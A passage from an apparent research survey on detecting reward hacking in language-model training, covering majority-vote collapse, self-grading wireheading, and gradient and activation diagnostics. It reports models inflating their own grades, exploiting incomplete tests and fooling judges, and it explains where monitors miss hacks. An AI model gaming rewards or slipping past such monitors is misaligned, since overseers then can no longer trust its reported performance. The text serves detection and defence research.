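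Their explanation is that a small dataset changes the model only locally. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed account of why the number of problems matters. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others push all answers in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number. With N problems, each one receives 1/N of the training signal and so takes longer to settle on its own answer as N grows. The shared parameters receive signal from every problem at once. A larger dataset therefore gives an accidental shared push more time to grow before the individual answers become fixed. In Ding's model, collapse begins at about

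$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where δ is the size of the initial accidental push, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. In simulations, the threshold was at λ²NG ≈ 2.6. For a model that initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. If λ is 0.1, collapse then begins at about 500 problems, and if λ is 0.2, at about 125.

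An auditor can't use this to certify a dataset as small enough, because λ and G aren't known for a real language model. In Ding's test on a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. But predictions made from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

A stable training run can still teach a model wrong answers. He et al. trained a model on only 32 problems, chosen because its majority answer to them was almost always wrong. Its performance on two outside tests improved, but after 100 steps its majority answer was wrong on all 32 problems. An auditor should therefore test the model on the training problems separately from new ones.

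In *test-time training*, a model trains on the questions it has to answer, often a small set, without seeing the answers. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found an average improvement of 20.4 percentage points with majority voting. The improvement was 21.7 points with a refined version also based on how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was.

These gains can exceed what a vote among the original model's answers would achieve. He and colleagues applied majority-vote training to the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition. A vote among 1,024 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% of the problems right, but after training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If the model had only converged on its initial majority answer to each problem, accuracy could not have risen much above 50.8%. The theorem treats each problem separately,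 but in a real model, training on one problem can correct the answer to another. He and colleagues observed this when training on problems with mostly wrong answers corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.

Results were worse on code when Jin and colleagues tried test-time training on 279 programming problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Answers began to get shorter around step 70, later than in ordinary training, but with self-certainty as the reward, the share of correct programs still fell from 16% to 10%.

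They also examined whether training on confidence first could reduce the need for real tests. Training a self-certainty checkpoint from step 50 for another 40 steps with tests brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using tests throughout. The checkpoint from step 105 reached only 12.0%. A token-entropy checkpoint from step 105 recovered to 14.8%, so the damage wasn't equally lasting for every reward. Switching early might avoid running some tests, but it didn't produce a better model.

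Another response is to use the confidence signal more selectively. Lu and colleagues sort the certainty scores of each answer's tokens from highest to lowest and average them in ten windows of 100 tokens. One answer beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question. A few extremely confident passages therefore can't earn the reward by themselves. The method also excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens, so the model gains nothing by writing very short ones, and it skips questions on which all the remaining answers earn the same reward.

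Average accuracy across 12 maths and science benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 39.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 39.2% to 45.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 24.7% to 26.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the Llama model, majority voting did slightly better, at 27.1%. Adding the length rule to ordinary self-certainty training reduced the late decline but didn't remove it, so the rule alone didn't account for the improvement. These runs lasted only 115 steps, though, while He and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so the result shows that selection delays the problem but not whether it prevents it.

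### When the model grades itself

A model that grades itself can raise its reward more directly, by writing a higher number. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) study this as *wireheading*, or manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through implanted electrodes.

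Their formal condition has three parts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action, the manipulation, always earns 1. That action is available in every situation. Honest work earns at most some amount r_task on average, which is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A model that manipulates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most anyone could earn. Doing honest work for one step and then behaving optimally earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

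$$Q^*(s,a_{\text{manipulate}})-Q^*(s,a_{\text{task}})\ge 1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

where Q* is the best total reward available after taking an action in situation s. If honest work earns at most 0.8, manipulation is better by at least 0.2 at every step. The result describes the best policy under the reward, not how quickly training will find it or whether it will find it at all.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. In the "Control" condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward and the model gave no grade. In "Honest", the model graded its own answer but the outside measure still set the reward. In "Selfgrade", the grade was the reward. "Honest" and "Selfgrade" used identical prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect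 of using the grade as the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

On summaries, the Llama model's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality fell to about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. The gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. So a large part of the gap appeared even when a high grade did not raise the reward, and letting the grade determine the reward added about 0.37.

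The 0.55 gap may overstate the model's overconfidence. ROUGE, the measure of quality, counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the size of either gap. On sentiment, where the right answer is clear, the gap in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so decent accuracy doesn't rule out inflated grades.

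A model rewarded for stating its confidence accurately can learn to avoid answering when it is unsure. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to withhold educated guesses. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then incurs an average penalty of 0.25, even if the model correctly states 50% confidence, while refusing to answer and stating zero confidence incurs no penalty. The auditor should therefore log how often the model declines to answer as well as how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

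Self-grading can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues had models judge their own solutions to Countdown, the number game described earlier, where checking takes one calculation. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checks, but it recovered to above 0.5, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of two grading prompts, so the wording of the grading prompt belongs in the audit record.

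The training code can show how directly the model could learn to inflate its grades. Africa and Ting's updates covered the tokens of the grade as well as those of the answer, so when the grade set the reward, training directly reinforced high grades. If the code excludes the grade's tokens from the update, the model can still learn to write answers that its own grader overrates. To test for both lenient grading and overrated answers, the auditor can have the trained model and a frozen copy of the starting model grade the same answers, some from before training and some from after, and compare the grades with an outside measure. If the trained model grades the old answers higher than the frozen copy does, that would suggest it has become a more lenient grader. If the frozen copy grades the new answers higher than the old ones but the outside measure shows no improvement, the model has learned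 to write answers that the grader overrates.

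## Reading gradients for signs of reward hacking

Gradients show which way training is pushing a model, sometimes before its behaviour has changed much. An auditor with the training code and saved checkpoints can compare the gradients of separate rewards, track the gradient's size, or group rollouts by the gradients they produce.

The evidence for these methods is limited. Researchers have tested gradient size and grouping on ordinary loopholes, such as a prompt that leaks the answer, but not on rewards computed from internal states. Comparing the gradients of two rewards is simple, but no published study appears to have validated it as a detector of reward hacking.

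Gradients alone also can't establish whether a model is reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for rewards from an automatic verifier. If training uses only the verifier's verdicts, it produces the same rollouts, rewards and gradients whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so no calculation on those records can tell the two cases apart. The proof assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, but the same reasoning applies to a probe score or a confidence reward. The auditor needs outside information, either labels or an assumption about what correct behaviour looks like.

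### Comparing the gradients of separate rewards

When training adds an internal-state reward to a task reward, the auditor can take rollouts from one checkpoint and compute the gradient of each reward separately. (If the code doesn't detach the internal-state score, its gradient must include the direct path.) The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is

$$\cos(g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{signal}})=\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{signal}}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,\|g_{\text{signal}}\|}$$

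The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a task gradient of (1, 0) and an internal-state gradient of (−0.8, 2.4). The cosine is about −0.32. The sum of the gradients is (0.2, 2.4), so a small step along it raises the task reward only a fifth as fast as a step along the task gradient alone would. The internal-state reward still rises 88% as fast as it would with its own gradient alone, because that gradient is about 2.5 times as long as the task gradient.

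The cosine does not reflect this difference in length, so the auditor should report both lengths too. If the developer multiplied the internal-state reward by a weight α, task progress would be proportional to 1 − 0.8α. It would stop at α = 1.25 and reverse above that.

A negative cosine doesn't establish reward hacking, because a useful penalty can also slow the task down. A penalty on code that deletes files, for instance, may block some easy solutions. A more informative comparison uses labels. The auditor marks a sample of rewarded rollouts as correct or as hacks, averages the gradient of the log-probability over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, the log odds of a hack relative to a correct response then change at the rate

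$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot g$$

where p with subscripts H and G is the probability of a hack and of a correct response, the two s terms are the group averages, and g is the gradient that training follows. They derive this for a verifier's reward, but it follows from the chain rule and holds for any g. The auditor can therefore insert the task gradient and the internal-state gradient separately. If the difference between the averages is (−0.5, 1), the task gradient above contributes −0.5 and the internal-state gradient contributes 2.8, so the internal-state reward is what pushes the model towards hacks.

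The same analysis explains how hacking can reinforce itself. With a verifier's reward, the hacked share q of accepted responses grows if

$$\Delta\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\Delta\|^2>0$$

where Δ is the average for hacks minus the average for correct responses, and N stands for rejected responses. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The second is never negative and grows with the hacked share. If the first term is −1 and the squared length of Δ is 4, hacks become a smaller share of accepted responses while they make up less than a quarter of them, and a larger share once they make up more. The group averages change during training, so this threshold moves.

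### Why a cosine can mislead

Negative cosines between gradients are common in ordinary training. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of different questions in the same batch, using an outcome reward, and found negative cosines in 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%). Batches with many such conflicts tended to improve the model less on a validation set, and some made it worse. These conflicts were between questions, not rewards, but they show why the auditor needs a baseline, such as the cosines between task-reward gradients on different batches.

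Sampling noise also pulls the cosine towards zero, because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other. If independent noise makes up 90% of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.32 will appear as about −0.03. The auditor can measure this effect by computing each gradient on two separate batches. In this example, the cosine between two estimates of the same gradient would be only about 0.1. Dividing −0.03 by 0.1 roughly recovers the true value.

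Before comparing gradients, an auditor can compare the advantages that the two rewards give each rollout. This takes less compute because it requires no gradients, only logs that keep the rewards separate. *GD²PO* (2026) notes that adding several rewards into one number leaves training vulnerable when their advantages point in opposite directions. However, two rollouts can have opposite advantages and still affect mostly different parameters, so this step doesn't replace the gradient comparison.

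The timing of the check matters as well. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. When asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, one model replied only "1" (the answer is 4). Qwen3-4B's chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts was 22.0% with the summed reward and 58.1% when brevity earned credit only if the answer was correct.

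Their simplified model of this failure has three kinds of response. A useless response earns neither reward and starts with a probability of 50%. A short response, which starts at 5%, always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time. A careful response, which starts at 45%, is correct 91% of the time and short enough to earn the brevity reward 10% of the time. At the start, the cosine between the gradients of the two rewards is +0.48, because making the useless response less likely increases both rewards. Once that response has disappeared, training can only shift probability between careful and short responses, and the cosine is −1. The brevity gradient is now 11% longer, so the model drifts toward short responses even though careful ones were nine times as likely at the start. An auditor who measured the cosine only at the start would have found the rewards in agreement.

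Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. As an alternative to comparing single gradients, they train briefly on each reward alone, measure how far each run moves the policy, and treat the reward that moved it least as the most trustworthy. This method picked out correctness in every setting they tested. It takes extra training, but it captures effects that build up over many steps. A large movement doesn't prove that a reward is faulty, though, since a good reward can also require a model to change a lot.

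The recomputed gradients also need to match the real update. If the run used GRPO, the auditor should divide both rewards' advantages by the standard deviation of the summed reward, as the training code did. Optimisers such as Adam then rescale each parameter's gradient separately, which can change the update's direction.

Comparing saved checkpoints avoids these problems because it uses the weight changes that occurred during training. In the prompt-loophole experiment described at the start, Deng and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the weights at steps 20 and 80. For each weight matrix, they found the output direction that accounted for most of the change at each step and measured how similar the two directions were. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. In the layers of the hacking run with the lowest similarity,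 it was sometimes below 0.1.

This is the most direct evidence that reward hacking alters the direction of training, but it doesn't show that the change can serve as an early warning. The proxy reward had levelled off near its maximum by about step 50, so the hack was already well established at step 80. Auditors also seldom have a clean run of the same recipe to compare with, and without one it's unclear what similarity to expect.

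### The size of the gradient

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Training software often logs it already. Clipping, a common step in training, shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, so the auditor needs the norm from before clipping to see rises above that limit.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change in the output makes the reward fall steeply. Their argument has three steps:

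1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat peaks, where nearby parameter settings earn almost the same reward.
2. At a flat peak, small changes in the output also barely change the proxy reward, so the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different scores.
3. If the true reward changes gradually, similar outputs deserve similar scores. Any similar pair with very different proxy scores therefore reveals an error in the proxy.

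They measure the error with the Bradley–Terry loss. This turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first output, then penalises poor predictions. The extra loss of the proxy compared with the true reward is at least

$$2\left(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\right)^2P$$

where P is the share of output pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards more than K apart. L limits how fast the true reward can change with distance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bound requires K to exceed Lδ. If Lδ is 0.5, K is 3, and 10% of pairs qualify, the extra loss is at least 0.022. For comparison, random guessing has a total loss of 0.69.

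The second step assumes that the output is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread over a continuous space, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. The third assumes that the true reward is smooth. But language models choose discrete tokens, and it's unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward in mathematics is not smooth under many natural measures of distance. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

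If many similar pairs have very different scores, the proxy must be inaccurate and the peak can't be very flat. But it doesn't follow that every sharp peak has an inaccurate reward or that every flat peak has an accurate one.

To penalise the norm in practice, they compute the gradient g of the loss, take a small trial step along it, compute the gradient again and use

$$g(\theta)+\gamma\,\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon g(\theta))-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

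for the real update. The fraction is large where the gradient changes quickly, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and ε was 0.001 in their experiments. The table compares this with a KL penalty and with no penalty. The first four rows give accuracy on school maths problems, and the last gives how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
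|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rules for answer and format, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules for answer and format, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Learned reward model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 37.5% before training, so training against the judge without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The 0.5-billion model, trained against the same judge, learned to fool it with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The runs with rules for answer and format are closer to a reward that combines the task with internal-state signals, since correct formatting is easier to learn than mathematics. In those runs, the smaller model trained without a penalty focused too much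 on the format. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to image generators, flattening the reward by perturbing both the inputs and the parameters.

These results show that penalising the gradient norm can improve training, but the evidence that the norm can detect hacking is weaker. In the judge experiment, the norm rose as hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a second reward model to represent people's true preferences. They periodically reset the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy. After each reset, the norm jumped and then fell, and the error of the reward model used for training fell with it. Neither experiment gives an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate. The norm can also rise for unrelated reasons, including the unlikely tokens that destabilise models using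 tools.

A proxy can also be wrong in regions where its gradient is small. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could then encourage hacking and that monitoring the gradient norm could mislead, although they hadn't seen this happen. In the previous section's majority-voting example, the probability p of a wrong majority answer rose from 0.40 to 0.93 in three rounds. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that answer's logit is p(1 − p), which fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Once every rollout gives the wrong answer, they all earn the same reward and the gradient is zero. An auditor who took the falling norm as a good sign would therefore grow more confident as the model collapsed onto the wrong answer.

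Deng and colleagues found that a gradient penalty only delayed reward hacking through leaked answers. With the penalty, the true reward was 0.39 after one pass through the data, about twice as high as without it, but zero after two passes. This may be because copying a leaked answer earns full reward however the model words the rest of its response, which could make the reward peak there fairly flat.

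### Gradient fingerprints

The gradient norm describes a whole batch, but an auditor may want to know which rollouts are hacks. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that the norms of single rollouts did not help identify them. On maths problems at step 5, the average norm was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest solutions. The paper's method, GRIFT, uses the direction of each gradient and discards its norm.

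The gradient in GRIFT doesn't involve the reward. It is the gradient of the response's log-probability, up to sign, so it describes how the parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. The method has five steps:

1. Pass a set of prompts and responses through a saved checkpoint, and measure how much the activations change from each layer to the next. Select the five layers with the largest changes in direction.
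2. Add small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the attention parts of those layers. Freeze the original weights and compute each response's gradient for the adapters alone.
3. Multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, then scale the result to a length of 1. This is the fingerprint. Random projection roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest of two centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
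5. Read the 16 responses nearest each centre, and label the cluster with more honest responses as honest and the other as hacking.

Wang and colleagues used a language model for the reading in step 5. Each response then gets a score

$$S=\frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}+e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}}$$

where each d is the squared distance to that cluster's centre. A higher score thus means that the response is closer to the hacking cluster. The paper's introduction describes the opposite direction, so an auditor should confirm which one the code uses. The score also isn't a calibrated probability. A response with squared distances of 0.6 to the hacking centre and 1.0 to the honest one scores 0.60, whatever share of such responses are really hacks.

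The tests covered maths, code and multiple-choice logic. The maths and code prompts each contained a disguised hint, and Wang and colleagues counted a response as a hack if the model succeeded with a correct hint but failed when they replaced it with a wrong one. In the logic task, a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

One baseline for GRIFT was a text monitor, a larger language model that read each response for signs of hacking. The other, TRACE, cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately. A model that uses a leaked answer can often answer correctly after very little reasoning, so early success is suspicious.

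The results are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths, early in training | 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Code | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
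| Logic | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |

Part of the advantage may come from the 32 inspected responses, since the other two methods used no labels. Clustering activations from the same layers, with the same kind of labelling, gave an F1 of 0.65 on maths at step 5, which suggests the gradients contributed something beyond the activations. Selecting layers, rather than putting adapters in every layer, raised F1 on logic at step 5 from 0.73 to 0.83 and cut the average time per response from 10.2 minutes to 2.8.

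On maths, GRIFT failed once more than 90% of responses were hacks, and its F1 dropped to 0.16 at step 20. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so when almost every response is a hack, it splits the hacks between both clusters. For the same reason, GRIFT could also fail when hacks are very rare, which may be when an auditor most wants a warning. Two clusters can also be too few. In the logic task, a third group had appeared by step 25, and F1 had fallen to 0.77.

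The reported F1 scores, including the 0.16, probably measure how well GRIFT finds honest responses rather than hacks. At step 20, 92% of the maths responses were hacks. A detector that called every response a hack would have an F1 of 0.96 for finding hacks, while one that called every response honest would have an F1 of 0.15 for finding honest responses, which is very close to the reported 0.16. An auditor should therefore report precision and recall for hacks specifically, along with the share of responses that are hacks.

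The cluster labels show only which cluster contains more hacking. On code, the language model judged at least 94% of the inspected responses in the honest cluster to be honest. But when Wang and colleagues changed the hints, only 55% to 59% of that cluster passed, compared with 9% to 10% of the hacking cluster, so over 40% of the "honest" cluster consisted of hacks. Before using the clusters to estimate how common hacking is, an auditor should test a random sample from each one, not just the 16 responses nearest its centre.

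### When training uses the diagnostic

Any of these measurements can become part of the optimisation. If a developer penalises the gradient norm, a low norm is partly a result of the penalty, so it is no longer independent evidence that the reward is accurate.

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT as a data filter. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses with correct final answers, kept those that GRIFT rated as honest, and fine-tuned the model on them. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1% on maths and from 19.6% to 23.3% on code. Models trained without the loophole reached 48.4% and 36.5%. However, 12% of the maths responses that the filter kept still failed the test with changed hints. Fine-tuning therefore reinforced some of the hacks that GRIFT missed, so GRIFT can't serve as a held-out monitor for the resulting model.

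*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with other monitors. When training penalised or filtered out behaviour that a monitor flagged, detectable hacking became rare, but undetectable hacking remained common.

A gradient comparison can also be used as a reward. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, computed a compact gradient vector for each correct rollout and gave the rollout a bonus if its vector had a high cosine with that of an expert's solution. With this bonus, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 2026 maths competition was 9.2%, compared with 8.0% under ordinary GRPO. The average cosine among correct rollouts rose from 0.10 to 0.42 during training, as expected when it is rewarded. In a sample of six problems, correct solutions that used the expert's method averaged 0.45, while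 those that used another method averaged 0.13. A higher cosine may therefore reflect imitation of the expert as well as better reasoning. When the researchers dropped the reward for correct answers and kept only the cosine, performance fell well below the baseline.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would be to train models on an internal-state reward whose target researchers can measure. Majority voting on maths problems is convenient because researchers can use an answer key to detect when the reward stops tracking accuracy. He and colleagues' runs on small and large datasets already include stable and collapsing cases to compare. Dataset size could affect gradients even without a collapse, so the test would also need other pairs of healthy and failing runs, such as runs that differ in the number of rollouts per problem.

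At each checkpoint, one group of researchers would compute the cosine, the norm and the fingerprints without seeing the answer key. Another group would use the key to find the step where accuracy began to fall. Comparing their results would show how often each diagnostic gave a warning before the fall, how many steps before, and how often it gave a false alarm in a healthy run. Even if 20 healthy runs produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

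A second experiment could penalise a probe's score on coding tasks, with hidden tests to identify hacks. It would need versions with the direct path open and closed, because a diagnostic that detects a change in the text might miss a change in the activations alone. Some versions should leave out the loophole, to check that the diagnostics respond to hacking and not just to the penalty.

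## Reading activations for early signs of reward hacking

A model may represent a loophole in its activations before it starts exploiting the loophole often. If the developer saved checkpoints, an auditor can measure how strongly a concept such as "shortcut" appears in each checkpoint's activations and check whether that measurement rose before the hacking rate did.

Several 2026 studies found activation readings that distinguish well between reward hacks and honest work. The evidence that a reading can warn of hacking many training steps ahead comes mainly from one study, which didn't test the warning on new training runs.

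### Following a concept across checkpoints

The auditor starts with pairs of examples that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a pair about a metric that counts closed support tickets. In one sentence the speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and in the other the speaker decides to fix the underlying problem. The mean difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence gives a direction, d, which points towards the shortcut. A checkpoint's reading is its average position along d over n test inputs:

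$$S_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d\cdot h_i^{(t)}}{\|d\|}$$

Here h is the activation that checkpoint t computes on input i. The auditor keeps d fixed and plots S alongside the share of rollouts that contain reward hacking.

The test inputs have to stay fixed across checkpoints too. Suppose the reading at every checkpoint is 2 on text that contains a hack and 0 on honest text. If the auditor reads each checkpoint's own rollouts, and the share containing hacks rises from 10% to 60%, the average reading rises from 0.2 to 1.2. That average tracks hacking perfectly, but the model's response to any given text hasn't changed, and counting the hacks would have been just as informative. On a fixed set of texts, half of them hacks, the average would stay at 1.

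If a reading rises on fixed inputs, the model must have changed, but the change may not involve the concept. For example, training might increase the norm of all the activations, which would raise readings along many directions at once. The auditor can check for this by plotting readings along a few unrelated directions on the same inputs. The auditor can also rebuild the concept's direction from a later checkpoint and compare it with the original. Wu and Tang found a cosine of at least 0.99 between their directions before and after reinforcement learning, so the original directions still fitted the trained models.

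### PRIME: does the model know how to fool the tests?

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME; Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) examines what a model learns about the gap between its reward and its task. PRIME has three parts: assessing whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and reasoning about how a wrong solution could pass.

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests that a program could exploit in three ways, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They identified the hacks with a complete set of tests kept out of training. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same tasks and solutions, asked questions about them, and recorded the activation on the last token of each question, before the model answered. Two judge models scored the answers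 from 0 to 5. At step 200, the researchers built a direction for each part from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring cases, then applied it to the other checkpoints.

| Part of PRIME | Step when activations showed it | Step when answers showed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assessing correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the test result | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, meaning hacking in at least 25% of rollouts at two consecutive checks, began around step 164. Warning signs appeared in the activations well before that, but only four to seven steps before they appeared in the model's answers to questions. Asking the model questions would therefore have given almost as early a warning, without access to its activations.

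The comparison is also with when hacking became frequent, not with the first hack. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already returning the always-equal object at step 40, long before its activations showed reasoning about exploits. An auditor who ran the complete tests on enough rollouts might have found the problem sooner. Because the directions came from step 200, an auditor can use them to date a change in saved checkpoints, but nobody watching the run live could have used them at step 96.

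To test whether the three parts could predict hacking, the researchers combined them into one score, the share of known hacks on which the model's answers showed all three. The score is based on answers, not activations. Averaged over runs, it passed 0.35 around step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking. They call that threshold descriptive and say the order is the same at nearby thresholds. The threshold doesn't look especially low, since 0.35 is 45% of the score's eventual level, while the 25% threshold for hacking is 38% of the eventual hacking rate.

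The score also gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate didn't. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores, 18% for middling scores and 37% for high scores. This analysis used 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model, so there were far fewer than 200 independent tests. Beigi and colleagues don't report a test on held-out runs or a false alarm rate.

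One of their experiments shows how a false alarm could arise. Around step 180, they copied the model and continued training with the complete tests as the reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. Using the score to forecast hacking would therefore have given the wrong answer for as long as the complete tests stayed in place. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure the model's ability to hack, while the reward determines whether it uses that ability.

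Some evidence suggests that the directions contribute to hacking. Removing all three from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, removing them also led to fewer partly correct solutions and more ordinary failures, so the directions affect more than hacking.

### The shortcut direction

Wu and Tang compared three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of evaluation. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on coding problems and let the models rewrite the function that tested their code. For each concept, they wrote 80 sentence pairs on subjects other than coding and used 60 of them to build a direction in the models' activations. Every direction sorted all of the other 20 pairs correctly.

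During training, the shortcut reading rose with the hacking rate, but it stayed level in runs where the models couldn't rewrite the tests. It separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions built for verbosity, formality and code style. The deception reading rose only modestly. The evaluation-awareness reading rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

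Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. Their choice of sentences may partly explain this result. Their sample shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is close to a definition of reward hacking, while some of the deception sentences describe hidden agendas and pretending to cooperate. Different deception sentences might have tracked hacking better.

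These readings came from each step's own rollouts, so the rise partly reflects the growing number of hacks in the text. The experiment was also a poor test of early warning, because the models tried to rewrite the tests in many rollouts from the first step, though most of those attempts failed. The models went back to honest solving around step 10, and successful hacking became the main behavior from about step 25. It would be useful to know whether the shortcut reading on fixed inputs stayed high during the honest period. The study doesn't report a lead time or a false alarm rate at a set threshold.

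An auditor who reuses the method should check which token's activation the code reads. When Wu and Tang turn the reading into a training penalty, they describe using the activation at the last token of the prompt. The model computes that activation before it writes anything, so it is identical for every rollout on that prompt and can't be used to tell a hack from an honest answer.

### Warnings while the model is writing

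"Early" can also mean early within one response, before the model has finished writing a hack. Such a warning could stop that response, but it doesn't predict that hacking will become more common later in training.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They converted the models' activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few features out of thousands. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to identify which version had produced the activations.

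They tested the classifier on models trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Its average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's labels of the answers, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the 5% mixtures and between 0.86 and 0.94 for the 90% mixtures. How the score changed over the course of a response depended on the model. Llama's score started high and fell, Qwen's rose towards the end, and Falcon's pattern varied with the mixture.

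The mixtures were separate models, not successive checkpoints of one run, so the study couldn't measure lead time in training steps. It also doesn't report a false alarm rate. The classifier's labels recorded which model wrote a text, not whether the text contained a hack, so it may have learned differences in subject or style between the two training sets. Wilhelm and colleagues used a separate judge for the test, though, which partly guards against this.

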